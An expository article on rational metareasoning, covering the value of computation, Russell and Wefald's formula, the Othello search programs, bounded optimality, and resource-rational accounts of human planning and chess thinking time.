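# Rational metareasoning: choosing computations by their expected value

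## What is a computation worth?

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how an agent with limited time and computing power should decide what to think about and when to stop thinking. In this theory, each step of thinking is an action, and the agent should choose steps by how much it expects them to improve its final decision, minus the expected loss from the time and computing power they use. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form between 1988 and 1991. Since then, AI researchers have used it to design search programs, and cognitive scientists have used it to explain how people plan.

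A chess player with ten minutes left can spend a minute examining a tempting sacrifice or a quiet alternative, or she can move at once and save the time for later. The rules of chess determine which moves are best, so a player with unlimited computing power would not need to choose what to examine. Any other player must decide which lines to examine and for how long, as well as which move to make. Researchers use "object level" for the choice of actions in the world and "metalevel" for the choice of which computations to run before acting. A computation here is any step of thinking that the agent can choose separately, such as expanding one position in a game tree or running one simulation.

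### From information to computation

The theory adopts classical decision theory at the object level. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences obey a short list of axioms behaves as though it were maximising expected utility.

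In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard used this framework to put a price on information. Suppose a farmer can harvest today for a crop worth 60, or wait a week for one worth 100 if the weather stays dry and nothing if it rains. With even odds of rain, waiting is worth 50 on average, so she harvests today and gets 60. Suppose she can also buy a perfectly reliable forecast. Half the time she will learn that the week will be dry, wait, and get 100; the other half she will harvest at once and get 60. Her average rises to 80, so she should pay up to 20 for the forecast. This expected gain from learning something before choosing is called the value of information. A forecast for next month has no value for this decision, because the harvest will be over by then either way.

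Thinking can supply information in the same sense, even though no news arrives from outside. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this as a step from the value of external information to the value of internal information, which results from thinking or computing. The theory needs a looser reading of probability than the strict Bayesian one, under which an ideal reasoner already believes every consequence of what it knows and so learns nothing by calculating. On the looser reading, an agent can be uncertain about the result of a calculation it has not yet done, as the chess player is about whether the sacrifice works.

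Several people took this step before Russell and Wefald. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to James Matheson, who noted in 1968 that choosing computations is itself a decision problem and can be treated in the same way as Howard's. The British statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using the idea to control chess search that same year. In 1971 he coined the term "type II rationality" for agents that solve the metalevel problem optimally before they act.

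The formulation closest to the later theory came from work on medical expert systems. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*, divided the value of running a program into two parts: the expected utility of the best action available to the user, and the utility lost through the inference itself, such as when it delays a physician's decision or the physician can't follow the program's reasoning. The net value of computation is the increase in the first part minus the additional loss in the second. Horvitz counted both because exact probabilistic inference in networks of interlocking causes, which medicine often requires, is NP-hard, and no known method avoids running times that grow exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. When delay does enough harm, a rough approximation can have a higher expected value than the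 complete analysis, even though the user knows the approximation is imperfect.

### Russell and Wefald's formula

Russell and Wefald turned these ideas into a general account of deliberation in the book *Do the right thing* (1991) and the article *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) summarises the book's central chapter. In this account, the agent knows what each of its actions would bring about, but can only estimate how good that result would be. Its default is the action with the highest estimate, which it would take if it had to act now. A computation may revise some of the estimates and so change which action ranks highest. The benefit of the computation is the utility of the action that the agent then takes, minus the utility of the default.

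Against this benefit stands the cost of the time. Russell and Wefald assumed that the cost depends only on how long the computation takes, and not on which action follows it. This allowed them to separate cost from benefit. (The assumption fails when delay removes some options and leaves others, as it does for a driver approaching a motorway exit.) Since the agent cannot know the result of a computation before running it, it has to average over the possible results:

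net value = E[highest estimate after the computation] − highest estimate now − cost

Here E[…] is the average over results, each weighted by the probability that the agent gives it. The whole expression is the value of computation, and without the last term it is the gross value. Both are in the units of the decision, such as the chance of winning a game. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, contrasted this approach with earlier ones that gave a search step a "quasi-utility", which was only a stand-in for its real worth to the decision.

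A computation therefore has no gross value if it cannot change the agent's choice, however much it sharpens an estimate. If the agent knows that action A is worth exactly 0.5 and action B is worth between 0.6 and 0.9, a long calculation might fix the worth of B to three decimal places, but the agent will choose B in any case. Deliberating at length between two options known to be nearly equal is also a waste, because the agent may well change its choice but will gain little by switching. The formula also yields a stopping rule. The agent keeps running the computation with the highest net value until no computation has a positive net value, and then takes the action that currently looks best.

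Another consequence is that the gross value can never be negative, provided that the agent's beliefs are coherent and it uses the result correctly. Coherence requires that an agent's current estimate equal the average of the estimates it expects to hold after the computation. If it expected its estimate of B to rise on average, it should have raised the estimate already. The default action is still an option after the computation, so the highest estimate then is at least as high as the new estimate of the default. On average, that new estimate equals the default's current estimate, which is the highest estimate now. The first term of the formula is therefore never smaller than the second, and it is larger exactly when some possible result would put another action ahead of the default.

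Both conditions matter in practice. If a player's opinion of a sacrifice improves the longer she looks at it, whether or not it is sound, her estimates are not coherent, and further thought can make her decisions worse on average. The result holds only on average, so a particular computation can mislead even a perfectly coherent agent.

### A worked example

A small example, which Hay and colleagues analyse in general form, illustrates the formula. Action A is worth 0.5 for certain. Action B is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent does not know B's probability of success and considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, so it also values B at 0.5. It can simulate B, and the simulation succeeds with the same unknown probability as B.

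After s successes in n simulations, the agent's estimate of B is (s + 1)/(n + 2). One successful simulation therefore raises the estimate to 2/3, and one failure lowers it to 1/3. The agent regards the two results as equally likely. After a success it will choose B, with an expected worth of 2/3; after a failure it will choose A, worth 1/2. The expected worth of its choice is

½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1/2 = 7/12

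Without the simulation, the expected value was 1/2. The gross value of the simulation is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083, and the agent should run it only if the utility lost by running it is less than that.

An agent that could learn B's exact probability of success would choose B whenever that probability exceeded one half, and would expect 5/8 from the decision, a gain of 1/8. A single simulation provides two thirds of that benefit, but it can still lead the agent to choose the worse option. If B's true probability of success is 0.4, the simulation succeeds four times in ten, and each time the agent gives up a sure 0.5 for an option worth 0.4.

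In this example, a simulation that costs slightly more than 1/12 is not worth running, even to prepare the way for further ones. Hay and colleagues show that, when A is worth one half, the gain from one more simulation after the first n is at most 1/(4(n + 3)). This bound starts at 1/12 and shrinks as n grows, so no later simulation would be worth running at that cost either. They prove that the best policy is then to stop at once.

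### Two simplifications

The worked example has only one kind of computation, but a game program has thousands to choose from at any moment, and the value of each depends on what the program does next. *Do the right thing* distinguishes complete computations, which lead straight to an action, from partial ones, which lead to more computing. The value of a partial computation is an average over all the ways the deliberation might continue. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus its cost. To evaluate even one step exactly, the agent would need to know the best way to continue after every possible result, and working that out is usually far more work than making the original decision.

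Russell and Wefald made the theory usable with two assumptions. The meta-greedy assumption is that the agent compares only single computations, not sequences of them. The single-step assumption is that it values each computation as if it were the last before acting. The agent then needs only to apply the formula above to each available computation. Hay and colleagues call this rule the myopic policy. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the rule is optimal when each further computation improves the decision by less than the one before, and otherwise makes the agent think too little.

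### The Othello programs

Russell and Wefald tested the theory on Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Programs for such games look ahead by building a tree, with the current position at the root, the positions after each legal move below it, then those after each reply, and so on. An evaluation function scores the positions at the tips of the tree without looking further. The program passes these scores back towards the root, assuming each side will choose its best move. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, explores the tree to a fixed depth and skips branches that provably cannot affect the result.

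Their program, MGSS\*, has no fixed depth. A computation in MGSS\* is the expansion of one tip, which means generating and scoring all the positions one move further on. Let α be the value of the move that currently looks best, and suppose that the tip lies below some rival move. The expansion will give the rival a new value x, and the program has a probability density p(x) for what that value will be. The gross value of the expansion is

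∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α

Results that leave the rival below α contribute nothing, since the program would play the same move anyway. For a tip in the best move's subtree, only results that drop that move below its closest rival count. The densities came from statistics on Othello positions. The program can skip the integral for many tips by using Russell and Wefald's tests for irrelevance, which identify tips where no change in value could alter the choice of move, much as alpha-beta search identifies branches to skip. MGSS\* keeps expanding the tip with the highest net value until no tip has a positive net value, and then moves. It soundly beat an alpha-beta program that used the same evaluation function, while expanding significantly fewer positions. Russell and Wefald showed, however, that the single-step assumption is untenable in general.

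One weakness of MGSS\* was that it had to generate all the replies to a position or none, whereas alpha-beta search can abandon a position as soon as a single reply refutes it. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, introduced MGSS2, in which each computation generates a single reply. MGSS2 therefore has to estimate the value of positions it has only partly examined. If the opponent has ten replies and the program has scored six of them, the lowest of the six is only an upper limit on the position's value, because one of the other four may be worse for the program. Russell treated the missing scores as random draws from a distribution with cumulative function Q. The probability that the lowest of n such draws is at most x is 1 − (1 − Q(x))ⁿ, and the program uses this to calculate the expected minimum over all ten replies. Finding the exact value of a computation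 involves passing these corrected scores through every level of the tree, which is too slow during play, so MGSS2 uses precomputed tables and an approximation.

Russell played MGSS2 against alpha-beta search at two depths, again with the same evaluation function on both sides:

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins (MGSS2 to alpha-beta) | Nodes, MGSS2 | Nodes, alpha-beta | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
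| 2 | 8 to 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 | about 5 to 1 |
| 6 | 6 to 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 | about 61 to 1 |

A node is one position in the search tree. Russell adjusted the cost of time for each depth so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, and called the results preliminary. The wins are mainly a weak check that the two programs played at a similar level. An even split of sixteen games is compatible with a true winning rate from about 25% to 75%, and in eight games between equal players, a given player will win six or more about one time in seven. But luck in a handful of games can hardly explain a sixty-fold difference in nodes, so choosing computations by their value clearly saved a great many of them in this setting.

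It is less clear whether MGSS2 saved time, because Russell reported no running times. An alpha-beta program does little at each node beyond scoring the position, while MGSS2 also has to estimate what the next expansion is worth and keep its tree in memory. At depth 6, MGSS2 could spend up to sixty times as long on each node and still break even, but at depth 2 it could spend less than five times as long. Estimating the value of a computation also takes time, a difficulty that later led Russell to judge whole programs by how well they perform on their machine (bounded optimality).

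Methods of this kind did not displace alpha-beta search in the strongest chess and Othello programs. Alpha-beta was hard to beat because it needed little computation per node and ran on fast hardware. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used alpha-beta and examined about 200 million positions per second. Logistello, which beat the Othello world champion Takeshi Murakami the same year, also used alpha-beta, but with statistics to cut off lines that a shallower search had shown to be unpromising.

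Russell had expected larger gains in games with more possible moves, such as Go. After 2006, Go programs did switch from alpha-beta search to Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree selectively by simulating random continuations. However, the usual rule for choosing the next simulation, UCT, came from the theory of bandit problems, in which a gambler tries out slot machines and pays for every losing pull. Hay and colleagues object that a simulated loss only takes up a program's time. A bandit rule therefore simulates weak-looking moves too rarely, and it has no criterion for when to stop. Their own rules, derived from the value of computation, outperformed bandit rules in experiments on Go. Hay's *Principles of Metalevel Control* later started from UCT and used reinforcement learning to improve the choice of simulations in the board game Hex. The learned policies beat UCT when the number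 of computations was small and wasted simulations therefore mattered most.

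## How can an agent choose its computations without an endless regress?

Choosing computations takes computation, as it does in the Othello program MGSS2. An agent that accounts for the time it spends thinking should therefore also ask whether choosing what to think about is worth the time, and answering that takes time too.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, describes the regress as a series of decision problems. Suppose someone is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In problem D0, the options are sums of money. The saver also has to decide how to deliberate, so D1 adds procedures for reaching a decision, such as a rule of thumb or a careful calculation. D2 adds procedures for choosing among those procedures. The same reasoning justifies every further step, so the series has no obvious end. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes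 the difficulty in terms of resources. If an agent subtracts a penalty from a plan's utility for the resources used to evaluate it, the agent should also subtract a penalty for the resources used to search for the plan with the best balance of utility and penalty.

Some economists have tried to deal with the whole regress at once. Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that the problems converge to a limit, typically after uncountably many steps, and one could call an agent rational if it does what is optimal at that limit. Thorstad objects that each step takes more work to solve than the last and soon adds little, so the limit has little to do with the problem facing a person with limited time. AI researchers have mostly stayed at D1. They work out what the best policy for choosing computations would do, then look for a rule that comes close to it but needs little computation.

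### The metalevel decision process

Hay and colleagues write D1 as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. A state is the list of results so far, which is empty at the start. In each state the agent has two kinds of option. It can run a computation, which costs c and adds a result to the list, or it can stop and take the action with the highest estimate, which it then receives as its reward. If N is the number of computations it runs, a policy is worth

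E[highest estimate on stopping − c × N]

An optimal policy can't compute too much on average. It does at least as well as stopping at once, so its expected spending, c times the expected N, is no more than the expected improvement in the decision. That improvement is at most the value of perfect information, which is the gain from learning everything relevant before choosing. Hence

E[N] ≤ value of perfect information / c

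In the earlier example, where A was worth 0.5 and B's probability of success was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, learning that probability was worth 1/8. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by c = 0.001, the best policy runs at most 125 simulations on average. Hay and colleagues prove that, for this kind of problem, the best policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 here.

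Other problems have no absolute limit. In another of their examples, A is again worth 0.5, but B's probability of success is either 1/3 or 2/3, with even odds. Each success doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each failure halves them, so only the difference between successes and failures matters. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by 0.005, the best policy is to continue until that difference reaches two. When the counts are equal, the next two simulations leave them equal with probability 4/9 (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but the arithmetic gives 4/9), which returns the agent to where it began. About once in 3,300 cases, it will still be undecided after 20 simulations. By then it has lost 0.1 in utility, more than the 1/12 that perfect information would have added. It should still continue, because it can't recover that loss and the next simulations are worth as much as the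 first ones were.

### Why simulations are not slot machines

UCT applies a bandit rule called UCB1, which scores each option by its average result so far plus a bonus for options with few trials. Hay and colleagues object to bandit rules, and the metalevel decision process makes their objection precise. Each simulation subtracts c from the agent's total reward whether it succeeds or fails, and only the final choice earns anything. Statisticians call this a selection problem.

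Bandit problems and selection problems also have different kinds of solutions. John Gittins proved in 1979 that, in a standard class of bandit problems, the best strategy scores each machine on its own record alone and always plays the machine with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show by example that no such scores exist for selection problems. Suppose an agent can choose action X, which is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, action Y, which is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, or a fallback of known worth. Before choosing, it can examine X or Y to learn its exact worth, but each examination reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2. If the fallback is worth 0, the agent should examine X first, which gives it 1.05 on average, against 1.0125 if it starts with Y. If the fallback is worth 1, it should start with Y, which gives it 1.2 on average, against 1.1375 if it starts with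 X. X and Y are the same in both cases, but learning that Y is worth only 0.25 is more useful when the agent has a better fallback.

In tests with 25 options and fixed budgets of 200 to 2,000 simulations, UCB1 always led to considerably worse choices than rules based on the value of information.

### Stopping too early

The myopic policy optimizes the right objective, but it values each computation as if it were the last, so it can miss the benefit of several computations together. Suppose that A is worth 0.7 for certain and that B's probability of success is again equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One successful simulation raises the estimate for B only to 2/3, which is below 0.7, so no single result can change the choice. The myopic policy therefore gives the simulation a gross value of zero and chooses A immediately, however little compute each simulation uses.

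Now consider the plan "simulate B once, and again if the first simulation succeeds". The first succeeds with probability 1/2, and after a success the second succeeds with probability 2/3, so the agent sees two successes with probability 1/3. B's estimate is then 3/4, and switching to B gains 0.05. The plan's expected gain is

1/3 × (3/4 − 7/10) = 1/60

The agent always runs the first simulation and has a 50% chance of running the second, so it runs 1.5 on average. The plan is therefore worthwhile whenever each simulation reduces utility by less than (1/60)/1.5 = 1/90, or about 0.011.

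Hay and colleagues prove that the myopic policy never continues when the optimal policy would stop, so its only stopping error is to stop too early. They also prove that stopping now is optimal if the myopic policy would stop now and after every possible further result. In their tests with 25 options, reducing the penalty for each simulation soon stopped helping the myopic policy, because it quickly reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

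### How hard is the metalevel problem?

An agent could avoid these errors by solving the metalevel problem exactly, but this is often harder than making the original decision. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) studies three tasks that most metareasoning systems must handle in some form.

Dividing computing time between several problems can itself be a hard problem. Suppose a newspaper has a few hours to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and it knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on one city and two on another, which saves 2.5. With six hours, the best plan changes completely, and it should spend all six on the third city to save 4. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large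 case quickly. The problem becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a city always saves less than the hour before, but many algorithms have a set-up phase that yields nothing at first.

Deciding which of several actions to evaluate is also NP-hard, even when a single step determines each action's value. Choosing a sequence of tests to identify the state of the world is PSPACE-hard, which researchers believe makes it harder still. These are worst-case results, and Conitzer and Sandholm do not offer them as an argument against metareasoning. The results imply that no general method is always both exact and fast, unless widely held beliefs about computational complexity are wrong.

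Lin and colleagues (2015) reached a seemingly more hopeful result in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*. They considered an agent with a single planning program, such as a Mars rover planning its route as a sandstorm approaches. At each moment, the rover either runs the program a little longer or acts on the current plan. Solving this metalevel problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion. This problem is easier than Conitzer and Sandholm's tasks partly because the agent decides only whether to think, not what to think about.

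Even so, Lin and colleagues call optimal metareasoning utterly impractical. Their method for setting up the metalevel problem runs the planner to the end and records every step, so the rover already has a finished plan by the time the problem is set up. Metareasoning also adds enough work that the agent must decide how to divide its time between metareasoning and planning, which restarts the regress. Their own algorithms return to considering one step of thought at a time.

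### Rules that look further ahead

Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It considers computation sequences of any length, provided each sequence concerns a single action. For each action, it compares the plans for studying that action with the best current estimate among the others. This splits a problem with k actions into k small ones, so the work grows only in proportion to k. In the example with A worth 0.7, only B is uncertain, so the blinkered policy is optimal and finds the two-step plan. It clearly beat all the other rules in the tests with 25 options. However, it requires each computation to give information about only one action, which isn't true in planning, where two routes may share a road.

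For Go, where the program has no prior probabilities for its moves, Hay and colleagues used a related rule based on an upper bound on the value of a batch of simulations of one move. They added it to Pachi, a strong open-source Go program, to choose simulations at the root, and kept UCT deeper in the tree. The program stopped early when no move was worth more simulations and saved the unused ones for later turns. On a 9×9 board with 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of games against Pachi's own UCT player. Each test had 1,000 games, so chance can't explain that margin. But they set the stopping threshold using games of the same kind, and they limited the number of simulations rather than the time, so the result doesn't account for the time it takes to apply the rule.

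Another approach is to learn the rule in advance. *Learning to select computations*, by Callaway and colleagues, uses the fact that the gross value of a computation usually lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate, its myopic value and the value of perfect information. Their program estimates the gross value as a weighted average of these two and a third quantity, the value of perfect information about only the matters that the computation bears on. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program learns the weights by practicing on simulated problems and keeping the weights that earn the most reward. The table shows average rewards after subtracting the cost of computation.

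| Policy | Choosing among 2 to 5 options | Planning in a tree, per step |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 | too slow to compute for larger trees |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 (adapted version) |
| Learned | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The learned policy earned 99.1% of the optimal reward when choosing among options, and 98.4% on trees small enough for Callaway and colleagues to compute the optimum. A deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method without the policy's built-in quantities, earned only 0.58 on the choice among options, despite more than five times as much training. The theory of the value of computation therefore contributed a good deal to the result.

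They also tested whether the learned policy was worth its running time. In their scenario, an official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and each weather simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The policy took one to three milliseconds to choose a simulation. Even when they counted each choice as 3.6 seconds, the official lost time for at most one simulation over the day, and the policy made better decisions than spreading simulations evenly. An even spread is a weak baseline because it ignores the results as they come in, but the test still shows that the regress does little harm when the metalevel rule takes very little time compared with the computations it selects. They did not count training time, which makes sense only if the official will use the policy many times.

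### Optimising the program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) gives a general definition of rationality that reflects this shift from making single decisions to designing the agent in advance. It compares four standards of rationality. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed. No real machine can do this in a world that changes while the machine calculates. A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think, but a chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Metalevel rationality, which is Good's type II rationality, requires the best sequence of computations for each decision but ignores the computation needed to find that sequence.

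Bounded optimality applies to the whole program. Let M be a machine, and let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l achieves when it runs on M in a set of environments E, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that M can run has a higher V.

This definition ends the regress because V depends only on what happens in the world. A program that spends too long choosing its computations acts late and gets a lower score. If some metareasoning, or even some reasoning about metareasoning, raises the score despite the time it takes, the best program includes it. The program doesn't have to prove that its thinking was worth the time. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) points out that a best program must also exist, because a machine with finite memory can run only finitely many programs.

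Russell goes further and argues that the notion of a rational action makes no sense for a bounded agent, because it would require calculations the agent cannot do. On his view, one can ask only which design would do best on average. Thorstad sees a drawback in a related view, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, that an action is rational if appropriate deliberation produced it. A traveller who books the first hotel that meets a few fixed requirements may be using a sensible rule. But if the rule makes her reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and her limit is five, and she then pays $150 for a mediocre one, she has still made a poor choice. Thorstad wants to assess the rule and the choice separately. Bounded optimality assesses the rule. The $100 room is still better by the traveller's utilities, but missing it doesn't make her rule defective.

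Russell and Subramanian constructed a bounded-optimal program for a simulated mail sorter, which showed that their standard is attainable. The machine reads the postcode on each letter and sends the letter to a bin. It must finish before the next letter arrives, which happens at an unpredictable time. It can choose from 40 neural networks with running times of 1 to 40 seconds. Slower networks are more accurate. A one-second network reads 59% of postcodes correctly, and a five-second network reads 99%. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the next letter arrives, the machine uses the answer of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects the letter if none has.

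A standard optimisation method provably finds the best list. The best list and the best single network both did the most useful work at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the list did about 7% better with the same hardware. A quick network at the start of the list provides an answer when the next letter comes early, so fewer letters go to the reject bin. The list's advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. Because the optimisation took place beforehand, the program itself does no metareasoning and runs its networks in a fixed order until it is interrupted.

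Few problems are simple enough for such a proof, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets it if, for some constant k, the program does at least as well on a machine k times faster as any other program does on the original machine. This must hold in the worst case at every level of complexity above some threshold. Computer scientists make a similar allowance when they ignore constant factors in comparing how fast algorithms' running times grow.

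Under the looser standard, a designer can build a program without knowing how much time it will have. The program runs a series of smaller programs, suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, in order until time runs out. Running the shorter ones first at most doubles the total time, and the deadline may fall just before the next one finishes, which can double it again. A machine four times faster makes up for both losses.

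### What the designer must supply

Bounded optimality sets a standard for programs but does not provide a way to find a program that meets it. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian admitted that they could not name the best one for chess, and expected that strict bounded optimality would be hard to achieve beyond simple cases. The designer's search is also a computation, so a designer who asks how long to keep searching faces the same regress as the agent. But the designer can search before any deadline applies, and the computation this uses is spread over every decision the program later makes. Agents that adjust their own methods while working have less of both advantages. *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (Godara, Alemán and Yu, 2024) notes that studies of metareasoning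 usually describe the best policy and leave open whether evolution, development or the agent itself does the optimising.

The designer must also assume how likely each environment is, and the best program depends on that assumption. If letters reach the mail sorter faster than the designer expected, a different list of networks would do better. Russell and Subramanian partly address this by showing how to learn the networks and their accuracy from experience, with a guarantee that the resulting program is probably close to the best. The guarantee holds only if future letters resemble past ones, which they note is too restrictive for an agent whose learning changes the situations it will meet.

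## Do people choose their thinking by its expected value?

In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) apply bounded optimality, the standard that Russell and Subramanian set for programs, to the human brain. They call a mind resource-rational if it makes the best use of its limited time, attention, memory and other cognitive resources, and they use the idea as a method for working out how people think.

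Psychologists need a method like this because many different mental processes can produce the same behaviour. Models of ideal reasoning narrow the choice, but experiments since the late 1960s have shown that people systematically break the rules of logic, probability and expected utility. A common explanation is that people rely on heuristics, which are quick but fallible mental shortcuts. However, psychologists have proposed so many heuristics that they often can't predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

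### The best heuristic for a limited mind

Lieder and Griffiths narrow the choice with a formula. Among all the heuristics h that a given brain can carry out, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of the resources h uses]

The result may be a decision, a judgement or a changed belief. The cost depends on how long the heuristic runs, which resources it uses, and how valuable those resources would have been in other uses. The formula applies Russell and Wefald's trade-off to whole procedures rather than single computations. A second version, for people who don't fully know their environment, averages the difference between the result's value and the cost over the environments that fit what people have learned from experience and inherited through evolution.

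People don't have to solve the formula to think. Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found a good procedure for most of the decisions people face. A shopper, for example, applies a rule such as "take the first one that is good enough". The proposal avoids the regress in the same way that a designer does by optimising a program in advance. It also means that people need not be aware of weighing the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes, as long as their habits of thought give roughly the same results as such weighing would.

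The method has five steps. Research on anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to stay too close to a first guess, provides an example.

1. Define the problem and its ideal solution. Here a person has to estimate an unknown number.
2. Assume a class of mental algorithms, a cost for the resources they use and a value for accuracy. The person might start from a guess and adjust it repeatedly, with each adjustment taking time.
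3. Find the algorithm in that class with the best trade-off. It stops when a further adjustment would take more time than the extra accuracy is worth, which leaves the estimate biased towards the first guess.
4. Compare the predictions with people's behaviour. Many of the known anchoring effects fit.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the problem or the assumed limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic.

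### How many samples are enough?

The third step can give surprising results. Suppose a person decides between two options by imagining possible outcomes. Each imagined outcome, or sample, favours the better option with probability 0.7, and the person chooses the option that most samples favour. A right choice earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing. The table shows how many points the person earns in 1,000 units of time if one sample takes one unit and carrying out each choice takes 10 units or 100.

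| Samples per choice | Right choices | Points if acting takes 10 | Points if acting takes 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 50% | 50.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 63.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 55.8 | 8.0 |
| 11 | 92.2% | 43.9 | 8.3 |

When acting is quick, the person does best to take one sample and move on to the next decision, even though she will be wrong three times in ten. When acting is slow, more samples add little to the total time, so she does best to take eleven.

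*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) also analyses a less favourable case, in which the person doesn't know how strongly the evidence favours one option, and the favoured option may turn out to be wrong. If every strength of evidence is equally likely, the paper's formula implies that a choice based on one sample is right two times in three on average, and a choice based on unlimited samples is right three times in four. Guessing is right half the time, so the first sample provides two thirds of the accuracy that sampling can add. If a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling.

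People's answers look as if they came from very few samples. In one experiment that Vul and colleagues discuss, participants estimated the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer matched that of an ideal reasoner who knew the real distribution of baking times. But individual answers varied in much the same way as the real baking times, as though each person had recalled one or two cakes. In another experiment, more than 100 people learned to sort objects into two categories, and each person's answers on seven test objects suggested that they had adopted only one or a few of the possible rules.

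These results show that people use few samples, but they don't show that people do so because sampling takes time and effort. If that is the reason, people should take more samples when more is at stake. Lieder and Griffiths cite experiments on repeated choices between two options that pay off at random. When the stakes are low, people tend to choose each option about as often as it pays, as they would if they took a single sample before each choice. As the money increases, they move towards always choosing the better option. This agrees with the prediction, but only qualitatively.

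### Watching people plan

Planning is hard to observe because it takes place in the head, so researchers use a computer game called Mouselab-MDP to make it visible. The player chooses three moves that take a spider through a web with 16 hidden rewards, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Before moving, she can click on places to reveal their rewards, working outwards from the start, but each click takes three seconds. The game is a metalevel decision process in which the clicks are the computations, and researchers can calculate the best clicking policy for any penalty per click.

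In the first of four experiments, 95 people played 25 rounds each. They earned 4.9 points per round more than random clicking would have earned, and 0.9 fewer than the best policy could have earned with the same number of clicks. About 82% of their clicks explored a path that looked best so far, compared with 52% for random clicking and between 75% and 100% for the best policy, depending on the cost of a click. They tended to stop once one path was well ahead of the next, as the best policy does, but they gave that lead too little weight.

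In the second experiment, 298 people played one of three versions, in which extreme rewards could appear only at the start of each path, only at the end, or anywhere. The best policy differs greatly between the versions, and people's clicks changed accordingly. For instance, when the extreme rewards were at the end, players followed a path all the way and ignored small losses along it. In the third experiment, 291 people could start by clicking anywhere. Those whose largest rewards lay at the end were most likely to look there first, and so planned backwards.

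The players also worked forwards more than the best policy does. When rewards were equally large everywhere, 92% of their clicks followed the order in which the spider would travel, compared with 76% for the best policy. This habit did little harm in the game, and may come from ordinary life, where people often have to think forwards to tell which situations they could reach. It appeared again in a fourth experiment, in which 93 people looked up hotel prices for a road trip.

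In seven of the eight versions of these tasks, the optimal policy predicted people's clicks better than any combination of familiar planning heuristics. In some versions, the policy included an added preference for planning forwards. The myopic policy was poor at both earning points and predicting what people did. People therefore seem to take some account of the thinking that will follow. But the screen displayed everything they had found, so they didn't have to remember it, and they got immediate feedback after every round. Lieder and Griffiths report that in earlier planning experiments, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and chose the same step as the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

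### Thinking time in chess

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested the theory outside the laboratory on about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. To estimate how much thinking was worth in each position, they compared two moves chosen by the chess program Stockfish. The first, from its shallowest search, stood in for the move a player would make without thinking. The second was the best move it found after searching to a depth of 15. The benefit of computation is the difference between the two moves in the probability of winning, as estimated by the deep search.

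In one chess position from the study, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen, but the deep search shows that this capture allows a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate. Thinking is worth a lot there, but nothing where both searches choose the same move. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when thinking could add 40 percentage points to their chance of winning than when it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Thinking time was modestly more closely related to its benefit in stronger players.

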